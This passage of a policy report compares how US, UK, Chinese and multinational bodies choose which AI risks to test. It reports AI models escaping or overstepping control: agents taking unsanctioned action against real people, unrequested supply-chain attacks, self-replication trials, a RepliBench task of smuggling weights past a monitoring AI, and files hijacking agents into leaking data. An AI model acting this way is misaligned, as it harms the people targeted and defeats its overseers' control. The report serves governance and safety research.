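DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the centre, is another example, since testers can apply it to both American and Chinese models. Other countries benefit from the test even though American officials decided it was worth building, because a chemical attack would be as deadly in Jakarta as in Chicago. The centre's November draft on measuring how much a model helps its users also contributes to shared methods.

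The October guidance and DualChem are consistent with the Associated Press account, because the centre stopped publishing results but kept publishing methods. The White House could let this work continue with little political risk, because methods seldom embarrass anyone. Advice on containing agents doesn't reveal which company failed to contain its own, and a chemistry test doesn't make an American product look bad unless someone publishes the product's score.

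The American record supports the claim that national interests shape testing, but the effect is uneven. It is strong in the choice of which models to evaluate in public, the search for one government's propaganda, and the cyber-only trigger for federal review, but weak in how the centre's staff ran their tests and in the guidance they wrote on containing agents. Some of the gaps in testing may also have other causes, since with so little money and no permanent director, the centre would have had to leave a lot untested even if the White House had never interfered.

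Other governments can reuse the American methods, but only on models they can obtain. They need only download GLM-5.2, but to test the American models that scored highest on ExploitBench, they would need the developer's cooperation and, as Anthropic's customers found in June, the US government's continued permission.

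## What Britain and China test, and which risks are left over

Comparing the United States with Britain and China helps show whether national interests shape testing in general, since the American record alone isn't enough. Britain shares most of the US government's security worries but has less at stake in the success of the leading companies. China has its own frontier developers, and its government has a very different idea of what counts as a dangerous answer.

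### What UK AISI dropped in 2025

The British government founded UK AISI in 2023 to study dangers such as AI-designed weapons and the loss of control over a superintelligent system. The institute also had "a partial focus" on social risks such as misinformation and bias, according to Meyer (2025). In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and removed bias from its remit.

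In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that UK AISI would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His own department would deal with those, partly through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for discrimination. UK AISI continued to cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and was told to test models "wherever they come from". Kyle kept loss of control in its remit too, reasoning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

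People disagreed about how much had changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said publicly that its focus had been on security "from the start", according to Fortune (2025). The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) cited UK AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign of a turn towards defense.

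Hogarth's account fits the AI Security Institute's output fairly well. The institute's list of its posts since February 2024, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes no title about discrimination from before or after the renaming. Kyle may have ended a promise to study the subject more than an existing program. The new limit on its work was also looser than it sounded, because seven months later the institute published a large study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters.

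### What it tests now

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (including biology and chemistry), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. The institute chooses among risks by asking whether the harm could be severe and widespread or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government body is best placed to deal with it. Parts of the agenda refer explicitly to national interest; for instance, the criminal misuse team studies crimes "that could harm UK citizens".

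By June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page gave a slightly different set of examples. It still had cyber misuse, human influence and societal resilience, but three of the seven areas now concerned the AI system's own conduct:

- alignment, or how reliably a system behaves as its makers intend
- control, or how people can oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned
- autonomy, which includes whether a system can copy itself or evade attempts to control it

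The other area was model safeguards. Biology and chemistry were missing from the examples, but the institute was still working on them, since it published two studies of biological AI on 26 October. It has always been guarded about this work, and the 2025 agenda gives no details of dual-use science.

UK AISI tests for loss of control by breaking it down into abilities a model would need. Its RepliBench has 50 tasks related to self-copying. In one, the model must smuggle out a set of model weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI system noticing. The institute also looks at what models do unprompted. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks nobody had asked for in simulations, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.)

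UK AISI disclosed that agents it was running in a routine cyber evaluation took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". After the incident, it tightened its test environment and investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. A public institute can evidently lose control of a test, as OpenAI did, and an international body that ran its own tests would face the same danger.

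On 29 November the institute's directors gave the government a broader warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors thought self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

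Burnham had the letter published the next day. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) links the letter to his plan for a G20 agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", and says that UK AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

The letter's main claim is a judgment rather than a measurement, and a testing body benefits when ministers worry about the risks it tests for. But the directors were open about their doubts, and their warning does nothing to help sell British AI, so commercial interest is a poor explanation for it. Loss of control is the clearest case of a national institute working on a danger that threatens every country.

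### China's content tests

Chinese regulators have concentrated on the content that models produce for the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, require the provider of any service that could sway public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The rules don't apply to a model that its developer never offers to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't cover a dangerous agent that a company ran only inside its own laboratory.

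China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the assessment in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard that builds on it, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. TC260-003 lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or damaging the country's image. Nine are forms of discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health. The other 14 cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

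The provider, or a third party it hires, needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Testers ask the model a random sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. A model that refused nearly everything could pass both tests, so in a third test the model may refuse no more than 5% of sensitive but legitimate questions on subjects such as history and religion.

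These are firmer pass marks than anything UK AISI has set for a cyberattack. But a model can get a high overall mark while doing badly on one subject. The document requires at least 50 questions on each form of discrimination, or 450 in all. If the bank has 2,000 questions and only the minimum on discrimination, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 225 of them. A model could give unacceptable answers to 90 of those (40%) and still score 91% if all its other answers were acceptable. The refusal test might catch some of these failures.

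The US and China both test models' political answers but want opposite results. The US centre marks a model down for repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives, while a Chinese provider can fail its assessment if its model contradicts the party on certain subjects. An international body could not adopt both tests, and a compromise between them is hard to imagine.

### Chinese work on catastrophic risks

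None of the 31 risks concerns a model that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon. TC260-003 advises providers to watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it includes no tests for any of these dangers.

Laboratories and universities have done that testing instead. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The laboratory's researchers sorted Chinese and foreign models into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for biological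 and chemical risks.

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a more alarming result in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They gave two downloadable models tools to operate a computer and had them try to make working copies of themselves. Meta's Llama model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen model in 90%. However, the weights were already on the machine and nobody was trying to stop the copying, so the experiment covered only one step of an escape, and probably one of the easier ones.

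The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in February 2025, links institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes but is not a regulator. Chinese officials can block a model's public release because of its answers about politics, whereas the researchers who test for loss of control can usually do little more than publish their findings.

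### Who tests for what

The table compares the three sets of testers. "Tested" means that the body has published results on the risk or that the law requires a test before release. "Partly tested" means that only narrow or optional studies exist. "No evidence found" means that no tests were found in the public record. This label is least certain for the US centre, which has kept most of its evaluations private.

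| Risk | US centre | UK AISI | Chinese bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tested: CAISI's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments | Tested: AI Security Institute | Partly tested: Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tested: CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, and DualChem | Tested: AI Security Institute | Partly tested: Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Loss of control | No evidence found: NIST's October guidance is advice, not a test | Tested: AI Security Institute | Partly tested: Shanghai AI Laboratory, Pan and colleagues |
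| Political content | Partly tested: NIST, on Chinese party narratives only | Partly tested: AI Security Institute, on voter information | Tested: TC260-003 |
| Discrimination | No evidence found in NIST's evaluations | No evidence found: Kyle excluded it | Tested: TC260-003 |
| Persuasion | No evidence found in NIST's evaluations | Tested: AI Security Institute | Partly tested: Shanghai AI Laboratory |
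| Effects on work | No evidence found in NIST's evaluations | Partly tested: AI Security Institute | No evidence found in TC260-003 or the Shanghai tests |

Discrimination and effects on work are the most neglected risks. The table also leaves out some harms that almost no one tests for. The UK's AI Security Institute says it set up its societal resilience team partly because chatbots had influenced young people towards self-harm and AI tools were undermining learning in schools.

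### Why the gaps exist

National interest explains the political row best. Each government looks for the propaganda or dissent that worries it, and none of the three is known to test whether models repeat its own misleading claims. National interest also helps explain the attention to cyberattacks, which hurt governments directly. In November an attack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, according to the Associated Press.

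National interest is a weaker explanation for the neglect of discrimination. A biased model harms people at home, so a government that cared only about its own citizens would still have a reason to test for bias, as China does. Kyle's decision reflects what British ministers wanted the institute to do, a domestic political choice that has little to do with rivalry between states. Critics who attribute every gap to national interest confuse domestic politics with that rivalry.

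Some risks are also much harder to measure. A model either retrieves the hidden text in a cyber challenge or it doesn't, but nobody has a test as clear as that for whether people could lose control of it. In a job advertisement from early 2026, the AI Security Institute said that risk models for loss of control "remain far less developed" than those for cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The difficulty of measurement probably explains why governments that worry about loss of control have so few results.

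Effects on work are even harder to measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot trial in which the institute gave 500 people common office tasks and let a random group of them use an AI model. On average, those with AI scored 25% higher and earned 61% more points per minute, but the difference in time taken was not statistically significant. AI made no measurable difference on one of the four tasks, which involved planning. No test before a model's release, not even a much larger trial, could predict job losses, because those depend on whether employers use the extra output to grow or to cut staff.

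But difficulty can't be the reason UK AISI neglects discrimination. Chinese providers have to write 50 questions on each form of it, and UK AISI could do the same. The Chinese questions may not be good, but a well-funded institute could improve on them.

Access to models is no obstacle to testing for discrimination either, since anyone with an account can put the test questions to a chatbot. Access matters more in testing for loss of control and weapons risks, where testers want unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and a view of the developer's own monitoring. UK AISI has tested frontier companies' internal monitoring systems by attacking them, which it could not have done without the companies' help.

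Companies can also steer testing by choosing which research to support. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary of the autumn Budget by the trade association techUK, lists £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, along with up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' contribution could be worth more than the government's. That is welcome if biosecurity deserves the priority, but nobody has reported a similar offer for research on discrimination.

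The remaining explanation is that another agency does the work. In June 2026 the British government set up an AI Economics Institute to study productivity, jobs and growth. The institute absorbed the unit that had worked with UK AISI on the office trial, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). In the United States, the National Security Agency and other security bodies share responsibility for the classified cyber benchmark. So an empty cell in the table may be weak evidence of what a government as a whole is doing.

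Handing a subject to another body doesn't guarantee that anyone will test for it, though. The Economics Institute studies the British economy, which is the right approach for jobs. But the Fairness Innovation Challenge supports the development of remedies, and Kyle's description of it doesn't mention testing frontier models for discrimination before release. The Budget also prioritised security. According to techUK, it gave more than £415 million to AI security, about 18 times the £23 million it gave to the AI Economics Institute.

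Better evidence could distinguish these explanations, because they have different implications. Lack of access can't explain a missing test when the model is downloadable. For example, the US centre's published assessment of GLM-5.2 has no test for discrimination, even though the model can be downloaded. Offering an institute a sound, free test of a neglected risk would show whether difficulty and cost had been the obstacles. If another agency is supposed to be covering a risk, it should be able to produce results for named models.

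The effect of national interest is harder to isolate because most dangers to foreigners are also dangers at home. An institute that regularly paid to test for harms that fall almost entirely abroad, such as a chatbot's medical errors in a language few of its own citizens speak, would be a strong counterexample to the claim that national interests decide which risks are tested. A record of the tests each institute considered and rejected, with its reasons, would be more useful, but governments have little incentive to publish one.

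On present evidence, no single explanation accounts for everything in the table. National interest explains the political tests, and the difficulty of measurement explains much of the gap in testing for effects on work and loss of control. Britain and the United States neglect testing for discrimination, which looks like a choice about priorities that either government could reverse without new science.

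### Where the agendas overlap

A common body may find it hard to start with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, even though testers in all three countries have examined these risks. Governments guard their best test material most closely on these subjects, and a state may want its own companies' models to be good at hacking.

Loss of control is a more promising area for international governance. No government gains when an agent ignores its operator. The British and Chinese tests rely largely on published methods, and researchers in London and Shanghai have both studied self-copying, in RepliBench and the Fudan experiment respectively. The US government hasn't published a test, but its October guidance shows that it takes the problem seriously.

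A common body could ask both groups to run the same tasks on the same downloadable model and compare their results. The groups wouldn't need state secrets or a company's permission. The comparison would show whether testers from rival countries get the same results when they have the same model, tools and number of attempts. If the results differed, the testers could look for the reason before anyone set a danger threshold for the test.

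But downloadable models are behind the frontier. UK AISI found in 2026 that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A body limited to such models would be testing for dangers that the newest closed models might already have posed for months.

If the new body started with the risks both countries already test, it would also leave out discrimination, effects on work, and any risk that worries only countries without a testing institute, as current testing does. Those countries would have to get their concerns added after the states with the laboratories had agreed on the first set of tests.

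## Whose priorities multinational bodies follow

A country without a testing institute could try to raise its concerns through a multinational body. Four such bodies deal with frontier AI: the European Union's AI Office, the Network of testing institutes, the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel. Only the AI Office can compel companies to act. The Safety Report and the UN Panel run no tests but cover the widest range of risks.

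### How Europe chose its list

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Such a risk must come specifically from the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The harm can be to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but a danger that affected only people in Kenya would probably not count.

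Legislators gave examples of such risks in the Act's preamble. They credited most of the examples to "international approaches", and the wording closely follows a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments had published in October 2023. Europe therefore took its first list largely from a group of rich countries whose meetings it already attended. The list was broad, including weapons, cyberattack and models that copy themselves, but also discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy.

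Independent experts then turned the Act's duties into a Code of Practice, after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. It was published on 10 July 2025, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it obeys the law. The Code names four risks that every signatory with a model in the top class must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but they have more say in which of those to take seriously.

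The Code's first draft, from November 2024, had also named large-scale discrimination. By March 2025 the drafters had moved it to a list of further risks for developers to consider. A legal argument for the change is that the Act is concerned with dangers specific to the strongest models, and much weaker models discriminate too. But Europe ended up with nearly the same priorities as UK AISI, which had stopped working on bias a month earlier.

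Another part of the Act covers discrimination by AI systems used in hiring, education and lending. The EU has postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, while enforcement for the most capable models began on time. Both parts are legally binding, so the order in which they take effect is a fair guide to which rules European governments considered urgent, or at least ready.

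### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that these include telling a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers first and keeps the formal powers for cases where these fail.

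The office first used these powers in late August, when it sent two sets of formal questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the office's informal talks. Arab48 reported instead that the 30 or so companies, some of them Chinese, were answering questions about safety and security. If Mondaq's more detailed account is right, most of the letters were meant to protect authors and publishers rather than anyone's physical safety.

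The EU AI Office required OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about the summer's break-ins after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The likely difficulty is that the agents got out during the companies' own tests, whereas the Act regulates models that a company places on the EU market. Henna Virkkunen of the Commission maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If a court disagreed with her, the strongest multinational AI regulator would have little power over the kind of accident that prompted this autumn's calls for an international body.

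The office is also preparing to test more models itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission is building secure environments for examining the most advanced models. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The adviser, Professor Abate, is known for his work on verifying and controlling AI-enabled systems, so the office may well put more effort into loss-of-control risks.

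The EU AI Office may not have the staff or budget to do its own testing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the office is short of testers, it will have to rely on what the companies send it, which will give them some influence over which dangers it notices.

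The office's powers depend on the EU's legal system. The Commission's decisions bind companies directly, the EU's courts settle disputes about them, and a developer that refuses to comply can lose access to the market in all 27 member countries. Those countries took decades to build this system, and they still kept military and national security uses of AI out of the Act. A world body could copy the Code of Practice within months but would have no court to enforce it.

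Europe also has little to lose from being strict. Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, so an order to withdraw a model would seldom hurt a European company, though Mistral is the main exception. The AI Office is therefore good evidence that several countries can jointly regulate foreign companies, but much weaker evidence that an international body would be firm with the companies of its most powerful member.

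### Joint tests and the members who ran them

The Network has no power over its most powerful member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They also made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, treated the new name as part of a trend. The American and British institutes had both dropped the word earlier that year.

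The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China, India and every Latin American country are absent, and Kenya is the only African member. The Network has published three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the test reports to establish what each institute did.

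| Joint test | Leads | Models | Subjects | US role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Co-led it |
| Language test, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan, with Britain for cyber | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Five kinds of harm in ten languages, and cyberattack | Comments on the cyber analysis |
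| Agent test, July 2025 | Singapore, with Britain for cyber | Two unnamed models in the fraud and leak tests | Fraud and leaks in nine languages, and cyberattack | None |

The American role shrank after the change of president. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still listed the United States as a member in July 2026, but the other institutes had run a joint test without it a year earlier. Adan and colleagues found no further joint test by October 2026. The Network had meanwhile turned to writing guidance.

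In the language test, the institutes examined whether model safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute gave both models the same prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Another AI model scored the answers, and native speakers at the institutes checked its scores.

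The models' safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, by up to 10% to 15%. They were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest against requests to violate intellectual property. In several languages, including Kiswahili and Malay, a model would sometimes begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions anyway. Each language had only one main run and few reviewers, so the results are a rough guide. Vij and colleagues don't say which results belong to which model, because the institutes were mainly testing their methods.

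Members discussed which harms to include, but the easiest to test were those for which questions already existed. The English version had 699 prompts. MLCommons, a consortium whose members include many technology companies, had written 400 of them, and a Japanese national institute supplied 48. The other 251, all on jailbreaking, came from a set developed by Meta, so a frontier developer had written more than a third of the questions in a test run by governments. A company that publishes a good test can influence what governments measure without attending their meetings, though there was nothing sinister in this case, since the questions were public and free.

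The institutes chose the ten languages partly because their own staff included fluent speakers of each, and partly to mix languages that have plenty of training data with languages that have little. In the agent test they dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. Neither list includes Spanish or Arabic, which hundreds of millions of people speak.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks in the part of the agent test that Singapore ran, half on fraud and half on leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, the user asks for something criminal. Others test whether an agent can be hijacked by a file that contains a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. All the agents' tools were simulated, so no agent could cause real damage.

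Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. It is the clearest case of a country without a frontier developer changing what an international exercise tested. Kenya did this by contributing tasks, without having to outvote richer members. Its control ended there, because Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the scoring, and in most risk categories they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

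Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes ran the main tests in all three exercises. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Canada is wealthy, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. The researchers worked from published reports, which may give the leaders too much of the credit, and could not tell whether Kenya had wanted to run models but been unable to. They propose giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the test. That would be fairly easy when the models are downloadable.

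Each government also pays for its own institute, which may limit the Network more than its rules do. The French institute has published advice for evaluators who are short of money, which AISI summarizes as first working out what decision the test will inform, and for whom. This is sensible for a single institute, but if every member follows it, each will pay for the tests its own government needs. A risk that is minor for all ten members but urgent for a country outside the Network may then never be any member's priority.

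### Two panels of scientists

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, to set out what scientists know about general-purpose AI. The British government provides the report's secretariat and chose Yoshua Bengio as its chair. He leads a team of independent writers, most of them academics.

Participating governments each nominate one person to an advisory panel. Some are scholars, such as China's Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but others work for the governments that chose them. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* shows that the EU picked an adviser from its AI Office and that France picked the official who coordinates its national AI policy. Panel members can comment on drafts and are supposed to promote the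 findings at home, but the writers keep full control over the text. Climate scientists have less freedom, since governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line.

The writers used that freedom to cover much more than the testing institutes do. The first full edition, from January 2025, examined weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also bias, privacy, effects on work and environmental harm. A panel of scientists can cover another subject by adding a chapter, whereas a testing institute needs new staff, new tasks and often the developer's help.

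The UN Panel has a broader membership, chosen through a more political process. The General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025. A June 2025 draft of its terms (United Nations, 2025) called for an open competition, after which the Secretary-General would recommend 40 people, taking into account expertise, geography, gender and nominations from governments. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

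In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The count doesn't include the other 72 members, so the result shows that opposition was rare but is weaker evidence of how much states care.

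The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and objected to UN involvement in technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could only abstain. China wanted building countries' ability to use and govern AI to be a core issue for the Panel. Britain asked the new members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

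These statements show that governments can influence the Panel by nominating candidates, lobbying over the list, and saying publicly what they hope the Panel will write. Once the members are appointed, a government has much less influence over what they write, at least until the next appointments.

The Panel published its Preliminary Report in July 2026, at a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. According to Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. They work for a center that had proposed such a panel and promotes a human rights approach to AI, so they may have stressed the findings closest to their own concerns. Even so, harm to women and children is not a separate category in any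 of the national testing programs. In September the Panel turned to the break-in at Hugging Face, which American and British officials were also studying.

The Panel's scope therefore seems to depend less on any one government's interests than a testing institute's does. But the Panel can only assess research that others have funded. If nobody has tested whether chatbots give dangerous medical advice in Hausa, the Panel can point out the gap but can't fill it. Companies and a few rich governments pay for most frontier tests, so their priorities can still influence the Panel's reports through the evidence available.

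Several of these bodies also involve some of the same people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and led one of the working groups that drafted Europe's Code of Practice. He is an obvious choice for each job, but a minister shouldn't count warnings about loss of control from all three as three independent opinions.

### Who spoke at the Security Council

Bengio also addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, at the meeting where Dario Amodei set out his proposals. A former OECD chief of staff complained in IPS Journal that, apart from member countries' representatives, Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry. No other speaker came from civil society or the global South, and none was a woman. The Council could have partly corrected this by inviting the UN Panel's other co-chair, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa.

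The same article objects to the choice of risks. Speakers discussed the existential dangers of AI, but the briefing left out harms that are already happening: AI's effects on work and inequality, young people's mental health, and online violence against women. The author also thinks the meeting focused too much on repairing the technology and too little on the economic system that has made a few companies so powerful.

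Part of the explanation is legal. The Council's job is international peace and security, and many of its members warned against taking over the work of other UN agencies, which explains why labor markets weren't on the agenda. But this doesn't explain the list of speakers, because plenty of people outside the industry could have talked about security.

Agreement with the companies is also poor evidence that governments copied them. About 400 scientists asked for action on escaping agents three weeks later, and Australia had its own reason for concern because an agent had got into its Medicare portal. A stronger version of the complaint is that the Security Council, whose decisions can bind every UN member, heard mainly about the dangers that worry AI developers. The UN Panel published evidence on a much broader set of harms, but it has no power to bind anyone.

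The IPS Journal article suggests a useful way to deal with powerful members. Countries in the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention assess one another's performance and adopt each assessment by "consensus minus one", so no single country can block it. If a new AI body had the same rule, the United States could not by itself block publication of a critical report on American testing, though it could still refuse to supply the evidence.

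The author wants evaluations to consider how AI affects people as well as what models can do. One objection is that a body covering every risk will test none of them well. Suppose the body can make 300 attempts in total, and a dangerous model succeeds at the task for each risk one time in ten. If the body tests ten risks with 30 attempts each, it has a 4% chance of missing any given danger. If it tests 30 risks with ten attempts each, that chance rises to 35%.

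Whether this is a good argument for a narrow body depends on what the tests are for. If a model has all 30 dangerous abilities, the narrow body will find nine or ten of them on average, because it never looks for the other 20, while the broad one will find 19 or 20. A body that wants to discover problems should therefore spread its money fairly widely. One that wants to tell governments a model is safe in some particular respect needs many attempts at the same task.

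The example leaves out the cost of starting work on a new risk, and that cost favors a body that tests for only a few risks. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons takes specialists, and perhaps secret material, before the first test can be run. But some neglected risks are cheap to test. Kenya's institute wrote its own fraud tasks, and Chinese companies already write questions on discrimination. Adding tests like these would take little money from work on cyberattacks.

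The UN Panel is better placed than a testing body to study effects on work, because the panel can collect evidence as it appears. The reply is therefore right about a few expensive subjects, but it is a weak reason to leave out discrimination or fraud in Kiswahili.

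## What the nuclear inspectorate can and cannot do

Neither the Network nor the two panels of scientists can send an inspector into a country to check what its government has told them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has done that since the 1960s, so people who want a stronger body for AI often take it as their model. Its inspectors follow rules that leave governments little say over routine inspections, but governments have far more say over which countries face inspection and what happens to those that break the rules.

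### From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

In June 1946, ten months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a new UN commission on atomic energy. Under it, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

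The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. That would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what was happening in Soviet laboratories. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the United States was still armed. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, calls the commission's six years of debate over inspectors' access and methods "near fruitless". The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, by which time the Soviet Union had a bomb.

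In December 1953, President Eisenhower made a much smaller proposal, for an agency to help countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The following spring, the US government told Moscow that it did not intend the agency to control atomic weapons. Twelve countries, including both superpowers, worked on a draft of the agency's statute in early 1956, and the agency came into being on 29 July 1957.

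The IAEA's Statute requires the agency to spread the benefits of nuclear energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not serve any military purpose. A country that obtained uranium or equipment through the agency had to accept inspectors, and other countries could invite them. Belfield notes that the first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Inspection became compulsory for most of the world only under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. In that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection.

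A modest agency therefore succeeded where an ambitious one had failed. That is encouraging for the scientists who want to begin with containment rules and a registry of AI incidents. But the treaty took effect 24 years after Baruch's speech, and by then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had nuclear weapons as well. An AI body that grew as slowly would come too late to govern any of the models that worry people today.

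### How nuclear safeguards work

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to roughly 3% to 5% for most power stations and about 90% for weapons. The IAEA uses nuclear safeguards to check that nobody diverts such material from civilian use.

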